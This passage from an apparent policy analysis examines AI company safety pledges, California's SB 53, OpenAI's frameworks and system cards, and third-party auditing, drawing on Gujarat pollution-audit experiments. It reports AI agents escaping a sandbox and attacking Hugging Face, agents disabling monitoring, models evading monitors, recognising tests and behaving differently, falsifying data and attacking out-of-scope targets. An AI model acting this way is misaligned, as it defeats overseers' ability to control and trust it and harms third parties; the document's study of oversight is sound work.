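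*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, such a programme attracts companies that want the reputation without the effort. The study avoided the main weakness of the White House scorecard by measuring emissions rather than disclosures about good practice, although the companies reported those emissions themselves.

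*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found, however, that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants. An accident destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Perhaps members kept the part of the pledge that also protected them, as AI companies seem to have done with the White House commitments.

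Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when such promises change behaviour. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and promised to police themselves, in return for lower penalties. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

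AI companies made their pledges in 2023 and 2024 under little explicit threat, which by this account is a good sign. But no inspector was watching them, whereas the plants Short and Toffel studied were already bound by a law that the agency enforced. Their results therefore suggest that an AI pledge would work best on top of regulation, and that officials should expect least from companies that have already broken a pledge. We can't tell from either study how large these effects would be for a handful of companies whose products change every few months.

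### Whether talk can pull conduct along

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argue that a gap between a company's words and deeds can be useful, because announcing ideals it does not yet meet can create expectations inside and outside the company that push it to improve. If critics punished every such gap, companies would promise only what they already do. The three scholars accept that companies can also abuse such talk to postpone action.

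Their theory predicts that conduct should move towards the promise over time. Some of the evidence fits this prediction. xAI eventually replaced its placeholders with numbers, Meta's framework improved, and Anthropic finished a difficult goal early. On pausing, however, the promise has moved towards conduct, since four companies revised it before any of them had publicly carried it out. Not every revision is a betrayal, because a company that withdraws a promise it does not intend to keep ends a pretence and leaves the public better informed.

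The more practical defence of empty pledges is that legislators can make them binding later, which has partly happened. California's SB 53, which took effect 20 months after the Seoul summit, and the EU's Code of Practice both require the kind of framework that companies had promised at the summit.

| Promise in Seoul | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Signatories give it to the AI Office; the public may see only a summary |
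| Set thresholds for intolerable risk that others can assess | The developer describes how it approaches thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The company sets measurable levels and its own criteria for acceptable risk |
| Do not develop or deploy if risks stay above the thresholds | No equivalent; the developer describes how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy | Proceed only if the company judges the risks acceptable |
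| Explain changes | Publish material changes with a justification within 30 days | Keep a record of changes and reasons for the AI Office |

California strengthened the duty to explain changes by adding a deadline and a penalty. It did not keep the promise to stop. Europe did, but it lets the company decide what is acceptable. SB 53 also leaves out some of the White House promises. Companies had pledged to report each model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. SB 53 requires the basic report to cover intended uses and restrictions but does not mention limitations, and because the law focuses on catastrophic risk, it omits bias and other harms to society.

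Nobody can show that these laws would have been stronger, or existed at all, without the pledges. Gallagher argues that legislators had to build on the industry's existing approach to get anything passed, and the veto of the stricter SB 1047 supports this. But the companies' documents then set the terms of the law, much as employers' grievance procedures did in Edelman's account of civil rights law.

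The conversion also gave companies a reason to separate their promises from their legal duties. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards, and Stelling and colleagues also found the older policy more comprehensive. Two months later, Anthropic removed its promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. xAI has a single framework, which it says complies with the Californian law (xAI, 2025), so it could face a penalty if a model exceeded one of the framework's limits today. To give the more demanding document legal force, a legislature would have to require companies to file the rules they actually use to decide on releases.

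## Checking AI safety disclosures that the law requires

Anyone scoring a voluntary pledge has to decide what the company is obliged to do. California's SB 53 makes this easier by requiring large developers to follow the frontier frameworks they publish. Much of the checking requires only the published framework and the system card released with each model. OpenAI is a good company to practise on because a watchdog has twice accused it of breaching SB 53, California has sued it under other laws, and its documents are detailed enough to compare.

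### Comparing the two documents line by line

Comparing a company's framework with its system card is much like scoring a pledge, with the system card as the evidence. The reader does best to start with the framework, because people who start with the system card tend to overlook what is missing. The reader copies each commitment, including any words that weaken it, such as "may" or "where appropriate", and notes the date of the system card, because companies revise them. The reader then marks each commitment as matched, covered under another name, missing, or impossible to judge from outside.

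OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which came out in May 2026, is both the company's framework for SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework that the European Code of Practice requires. OpenAI divides severe risks into four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control over a model. Risk tiers from 1 to 3 describe how dangerous a model is.

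The table compares some of these lines with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with what was then the company's most capable public model. The card's ratings come from the Preparedness Framework, an older OpenAI document whose levels include High and Critical.

| Line in the legal framework | What the Astra system card contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense has tiers 1 to 3 | A rating of Critical | Covered under another name |
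| CBRN threats have tiers 1 to 3 | A rating of High for biology and chemistry | Covered under another name |
| Harmful manipulation has a tier "subject to further research" | No tier | Missing, but the framework does not define the tiers |
| Loss of control has tiers 1 to 3 | Many test results and a rating for AI self-improvement, but no overall rating | Missing |
| OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out | A precautionary rating of High in biology | Matched |
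| Outside experts "may" contribute | Findings from several outside testers, some of them unfavourable | Matched, with more than OpenAI promised |
| OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | OpenAI's reasons for deploying Astra | Impossible to judge, because OpenAI gives no measurable level |

A reader can work out two of the missing tiers by comparing definitions. Tier 3 for cyber offense describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and OpenAI describes Astra's Critical rating in almost the same words. For CBRN threats, tier 2 means helping novices create known biological or chemical threats, and the High rating has the same meaning.

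The tier for loss of control is harder to infer. A tier 2 model does long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection across several evaluation methods. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to, but that may not be reliable enough for tier 2.

### Twelve missing ratings

In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul pledges, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group found no risk tiers in any of the four categories for OpenAI's three major releases since the framework came out: GPT-5.6 Preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

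The expected number of ratings depends on how one counts, but the number published is zero. A strict reader would expect nine, because the framework defines no tiers for harmful manipulation. Someone could also treat the two GPT-5.6 releases as one and expect six, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes the June release as a limited preview of models that would become generally available within weeks.

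It is less clear that OpenAI promised to publish the ratings. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", reviews the tiers before accepting a model's remaining risk, and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. It did not explicitly commit to publishing the tier itself. Forlini reports that each tier comes with particular safeguards, but the framework's tables contain only descriptions and examples. A higher rating would therefore not automatically have required OpenAI to do more.

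The allegation is strongest on loss of control. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the risks it covers include a model escaping control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no category for this risk. OpenAI could answer that the Astra card's long sections on alignment (whether a model does what people intend) and monitoring amount to a summary. Those sections contain far more evidence than a number from 1 to 3 would, but OpenAI does not say which tier that evidence supports.

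Forlini reports that OpenAI is "confident" it complies with SB 53. The company said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer framework explains how its practices align with legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) had described the two documents in the same way before the allegation, when it published the newer one on 28 May.

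OpenAI later added appendices to the Astra card on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on a line of always-on agents called dots. Its change log up to 29 September does not mention tiers. OpenAI does not seem to have dropped the tiers from the framework either. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks company policy changes, recorded an edit to the framework's web page on 10 September but found the substance unchanged. A current count would also need to include every model released since.

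An official at the AI Office in Brussels may be able to settle part of the dispute, because the office should have received a copy of OpenAI's "Safety and Security Model Report". OpenAI wrote that it records its assessments in this report, and that this is the document SB 53 calls a transparency report. If the office's copy contains the tiers, OpenAI made the ratings and did not publish them; otherwise, it may never have made them.

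### How two frameworks can come apart

Decoupling is usually a gap between a company's formal policy and its daily practice. But a company with two frameworks can have one formal policy that its staff follow and another, for the regulator, that they rarely use.

This could happen without anyone planning it. Lawyers write a document that covers each legal requirement, while the safety team keeps using the framework it already knows. The system card reports the safety team's work, so it uses the older framework's ratings. An official can therefore compare little in the card with the legal document, but much more with the older framework. Even if the official finds a breach of the older framework, they may not be able to penalise it, because the company has named the legal document as its framework under SB 53.

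SB 53 may not cover changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework either, which the company was already rewriting in August. OpenAI has promised to publish material updates to its SB 53 framework, with reasons, within 30 days, as the law requires. A prosecutor could argue that this duty extends to the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI wrote that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

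The evidence for decoupling at OpenAI is modest so far. Three releases used the older ratings instead of the legal tiers, but the definitions for cyber offense and biology are so similar that one sentence in each card could have connected the two. The records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on releases, would be better evidence. If they show that staff assigned tiers before each release, the problem is only that OpenAI didn't publish them. If the first tiers date from after the Midas Project's complaint, the legal framework played little part in the decisions it describes.

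A parallel framework does the most damage when the legal document leaves out a duty that the company accepts elsewhere. Anthropic's legal document, for example, left out the company's promise to pause.

### What an ambiguous rule was worth

The Midas Project's earlier allegation, made in February 2026 before the legal framework existed, was about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, that rating could trigger safeguards against misalignment, which protect against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

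The two sides disagreed about when those safeguards were required. The Midas Project interpreted the framework as requiring them whenever a model had a High cybersecurity rating. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI required them only when such a rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model.

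The readings lead to different conclusions only for a model with high cyber ability and no long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI based this classification on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already ranked first in the world on tests of completing tasks independently.

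Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to decide how to treat autonomy, which it could not measure well. In the legal framework it published three months later, OpenAI described treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy in February, the safeguards would have been required on both readings, unless its indirect tests were good enough to rule autonomy out.

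Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, points out that OpenAI wrote in the safety report's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Several outside commentators, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework's wording was clear. They aren't neutral, but no neutral party had the job of deciding before the release whether OpenAI's measures met the standard.

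OpenAI has not published what the disputed safeguards would have cost. For a sense of scale, Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that a later security upgrade brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In a hypothetical case where the safeguards would have delayed GPT-5.3-Codex by two weeks, at a cost of $10 million a week, releasing on time would save $20 million. If the Attorney General had a 50% chance of proving one violation, the expected fine would be at most $500,000, compared with $1 million if the wording had been clear.

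In this example, the ambiguity saves the company only $500,000 in expected fines, and the early release would have been profitable even under a clear rule. The larger benefit is to the company's reputation, because it can release the model on time and still say it complied. Customers and staff who would object to a plain breach may accept a dispute over wording. The company also wrote the rule, so it could have removed the ambiguity before it mattered.

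Attorney General Rob Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the February allegation.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of disclosure

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to California's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and accessed five customer datasets.

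Two months earlier, OpenAI had written in its legal framework: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." A sandbox is an isolated environment, and restricted egress means limits on outgoing connections. OpenAI had also written that it monitored for unusual activity to identify risks early. Both statements may have described its design accurately, but they gave readers little information about how well the safeguards worked. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says that it learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack.

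The framework also didn't fully cover internal models. OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has released to outsiders, but it assesses models it uses internally only "in some cases". The agents were running on experimental models, so a reader who checked every public rating would have learned little about those models.

SB 53 did not fill that gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a mandatory report. The statute counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody reported either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Newsom should have signed the broader SB 1047 instead of vetoing it.

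OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and on 26 August it published a report acknowledging that its models had bypassed the controls and compromised parts of its own research systems. SB 53 did not require the announcement or the report. This counts against the idea that OpenAI's disclosures are all for show, although Hugging Face already knew about the attack and OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret.

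### What California alleges

State prosecutors then asked for more than OpenAI had volunteered. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed records of the intrusion in August. California served its own subpoena on 30 September, as part of an investigation announced that month. The California Attorney General's office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

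California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes two general laws on its first page, but not SB 53. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law allows the state to act against interference with a community's shared rights. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from those practices.

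On disclosure, the complaint mainly alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public heard about at most a third of them. The larger figure might include many brief or harmless cases, but Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of the full set and answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

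OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri described an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The allegations remain unproven. The published reports might partly answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about the problem, but showing that other companies share the problem would not.

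The suit fits deception better than shared pretence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public, and the state learned about the 80 incidents by investigating. Suppose a deceived attorney general would sue in one case out of three, and one who had knowingly accepted empty assurances in one out of 30. The suit would then multiply the odds of deception relative to shared pretence by ten. But the suit followed a public scandal, which can force an official to abandon a pretence, so it is weaker evidence of what officials knew before July.

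Deception may also be the wrong word for some of it. OpenAI could not have lied about an escape it had not noticed, but it could have assured people that its monitoring worked without checking, which would be performative compliance without a deliberate lie.

The most useful documents for deciding between these explanations are the confidential summaries of internal-use risks that OpenAI must send the Office of Emergency Services. If summaries from before July described escaping agents and the Office raised no questions, a shared pretence between the two would be more plausible. If the summaries omitted escapes that OpenAI knew about, deception by OpenAI would be more plausible. Bonta's lawsuit shows how one part of the state government reacted, but the summaries went to a different part.

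### The inquiries in Brussels

Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in October the European Commission also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the breaches and whether any of the victims were in the EU.

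As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers were already disputing what the Act covers when the inquiries became public. If the exemption applies, Europe has much the same gap as California, where the most detailed duties apply to released models and the incidents happened before release.

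It is too early to call the Commission's restraint a pretence. It asked questions within about three months of the first disclosure, and it has had enforcement powers only since August. A better test will be whether officials act if they conclude that the companies' risk assessments were inadequate.

### When a model recognises the test

A company that reports every test result accurately may still give a misleading impression if its model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Developers usually measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by counting how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. This method misses any recognition that the model does not write down.

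According to the Astra card, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents and had Astra continue each one in a simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulations, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original, unsimulated work was 0.76%, so models occasionally suspect a test when there isn't one.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its more artificial scenarios. At one setting for reasoning length, Astra voiced awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for an older model, GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

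A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a result. Let t be the rate of misbehaviour in the test, u the rate in ordinary use, and a the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Suppose that it behaves perfectly whenever it does so, and that it never suspects a test in ordinary use. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other runs, so t = (1 − a)u, and

u = t / (1 − a)

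In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If it recognised the test in 50.6% of runs and behaved well in all of those, its rate in use would be about 0.34%, twice the test result. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. For Astra to falsify data that often in use, it would have had to recognise the test and behave well in about 99.5% of runs. The awareness Astra put into words is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although unspoken awareness might. Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because awareness was high and its testing period was short.

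The calculation cannot correct a result of zero, because zero divided by any other number is still zero. OpenAI reports several tests in which Astra never misbehaved, and it cautions that these results do not establish how reliable the model is in other situations.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies the targets as fake, the test overstates the danger. But the Institute notes that in past incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real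 environment as simulated before acting out of scope, so a model can also do real damage by mistaking a real environment for a test.

An AI model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each, much like a car with a defeat device, so its official results may not reflect its behaviour in use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the emissions test, whereas evaluation awareness can arise without any developer intending it. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning about grading and monitoring increased slightly during training. The direction of the gap is also less certain for models. Volkswagen's cars were always cleaner in the test, but a model may behave worse in a test if it treats the scenario as unreal.

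Unlike Volkswagen, which hid its software, OpenAI published the awareness figures in the same document as the favourable results. It also checked how realistic its simulation was by showing another model Astra's simulated work alongside the original record and asking which was genuine. The model chose the simulation 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would be chosen about 50% of the time, so this one was fairly realistic. OpenAI then compared only the tasks in which neither model showed awareness of being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, a slightly larger reduction than the 53% across all tasks. This resembles testing a car with its test mode switched off, except that OpenAI can exclude only the tasks in which it detects awareness.

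Because developers disclose the problem, regulators know that test results may be unreliable, and developers know that regulators know this. This alone is not a pretence, but it would become one if an official cited a low rate of misbehaviour as proof of safety and left out the awareness figures published alongside it.

### Admissions, omissions and revisions

As in moderation reports, the most informative passages in a system card are often those that make the product look worse. OpenAI wrote that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that if the model secretly underperformed in a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It also reported that Astra set off fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords. Officials can use these statements to ask specific questions about the next model.

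Candour creates legal risk for companies. The Commission cited Meta's risk assessments against it, and Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

Omissions are easiest to find in promises. OpenAI wrote that it will not accept further losses in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that they are aligned, but it did not state the limit. An auditor could ask whether OpenAI has a written number for it. The length of outside testing is also useful to know. The outside checks were real but short. Apollo had three days, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete the tests of how well monitors work when a model acts as an agent.

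Revisions can show what a company thought was wrong with its first version. On 9 September, six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about their own grading, saying it wanted to reduce confusion. On 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. The log records all three changes, but only someone who saved the original card can see the removed chart.

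Names and methods also change between models. The GPT-5.6 card has a section called "Metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model's reasoning about how people will grade or monitor it. In the Astra card, OpenAI renamed the section "Verbalized Metagaming and Oversight Gaming" and renamed one of its measures. The company also increased the number of types of misbehaviour it tracks from six to 11, which could raise the number of flags even if the models behaved no differently. It therefore makes more sense to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol using only the Astra card, where OpenAI applied the same method to both.

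## Designing an audit that changes what is reported

Apart from a few short outside tests, everything in a system card comes from the company that sells the model. An audit can add a judgement the company does not control, but only if the auditor has good reasons to report what it finds. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the strongest evidence on how to create those reasons. It tested changes to how factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat got their work and their pay.

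### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat set up India's first system of third-party environmental audits, because inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. The safeguards looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report.

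But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants under this system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

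The Board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the system produced unreliable information. The Board barely reviewed the reports because it thought they were useless for enforcement. Industry groups asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board did not follow them up, but they lost. This was close to a shared pretence, although the lawsuit made part of it public.

The researchers measured how false the reports were using backchecks, which are independent second measurements of a sample of cases that an auditor has already reported on. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, and 73% in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The backchecks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. If plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required, the backchecks would have clustered in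 that band too. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the backchecks found, probably because inventing a figure just under the limit cost less than taking a real measurement.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of backchecks were within the limits, and auditors' reports were 29 percentage points more likely to be.

### Four changes at once

The study covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

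| Change | How it worked | What it was meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot | Shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Central payment | A common fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit | Paying for a favourable result, or too little for real measurements |
| Backchecks | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings without warning, typically 10 days later | Inventing readings |
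| Pay for accuracy, second year only | The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Careless work for a guaranteed fee |

Auditors under the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a pollution limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants under the reformed system than at the others, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

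About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits rose by only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

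Nearly all the improvement from honest reports came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the Board was already willing to penalize them. It threatened closure or cut off power less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

Every reformed plant got the whole package, and the study was too small to test each change separately, so the result can't be credited to any one change. The changes also depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take the higher fees without doing the work properly. If backchecks were the only change, plants would still decide whom to rehire, so auditors would still have a reason to seem lenient. An auditor assigned at random still needs a fee that covers the cost of the measurements.

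The accuracy payments began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. When they began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend and to the other plants. That comparison was not randomised, so another change at the start of the year could have contributed.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors. The reform did not reduce the number of missing reports, and roughly 30% of plants under each system filed no audit in a given year. 3ie, which helped to fund the research, later reported that the Board was changing its rules to make audits independent.

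### Why doubling inspections achieved less

Meanwhile, the same team tested the simpler remedy of sending more inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, but compliance rose only slightly.

The extra visits were assigned at random, and most went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it thought dirtiest up to ten times a year. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, the only plants with much to fear from an inspection. In simulations based on the experiment, visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

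The two studies are compatible. The inspection experiment added visits, many of them to plants that the Board would not have punished severely. The audit experiment improved the information about every plant it covered, including the few that the Board would punish. In the later study, Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

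Random assignment works well for deciding who audits whom, but an informed official's judgement works better than chance for deciding where to look. That advice assumes the official wants to find violations. An official who would rather not have to act on a finding, like the regulator in the inspection game, could use the same discretion to avoid the worst offenders. A sensible compromise is to leave most checks to the official's judgement and choose a minimum number at random.

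### Who chooses and pays the auditor

AI developers have a reasonable case for choosing their own auditors. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and an outsider may need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor has to learn a client's books. They also note that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputations, but doubt that this is enough without regulatory oversight.

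A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, remove those with ties to the developer, choose one of the rest at random and assign it for three years. Developers would pay into a common fund, from which the regulator would pay the auditor a fixed fee. But the field is small. If four of the five auditors on the list have worked with the developer, only one is left to choose. Even then, the developer could not dismiss an auditor whose findings it disliked.

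At present, developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It wants its evaluators to be expert and independent, and to hold no shares in the company.

Before the arrangement began, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would not be one because it has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

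METR's record is some evidence against this. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. But Gyges is right that the arrangement depends on Anthropic's goodwill. A developer could punish an honest evaluator by taking back the laptops it provided, much as a factory in Gujarat could punish an honest auditor by hiring another one.

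### How much the auditor can see

An auditor may read only finished documents, question staff and request records, or work inside the company for months. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes giving each audit one of four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell such audits apart. The lowest level is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These labels would help officials because two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence.

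Giving auditors more access creates security risks. Anyone who can read a company's secrets can leak them, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. An auditor who holds a copy of a model's weights is also a target for thieves. Anthropic gives similar reasons for not publishing everything, saying that some of its information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

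Auditors reduce these risks by working on the company's premises and equipment. Six METR researchers received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a report on a Ukrainian news site. However, a company that supplies an auditor's laptop may be able to see what the auditor is looking at.

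Outside access can also improve what a company knows about itself. Anthropic found the three attacks it disclosed in July 2026 by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling material for METR came across a set of transcripts that this scan had missed. The set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing the records for an outsider was enough to expose the gap, without METR having to detect anything.

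### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show how access and control over publication vary even between one evaluator and one company.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk, 20 October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Could block or redact; did neither | Risk probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
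| Risk from automated research, 5 November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information | Risk low, but models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |
| Speed-up of AI research, 5 November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the most informative evidence | METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them |

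The October review covers the part of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* that deals with misalignment. Anthropic's argument in that part is a chain of eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in its case, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

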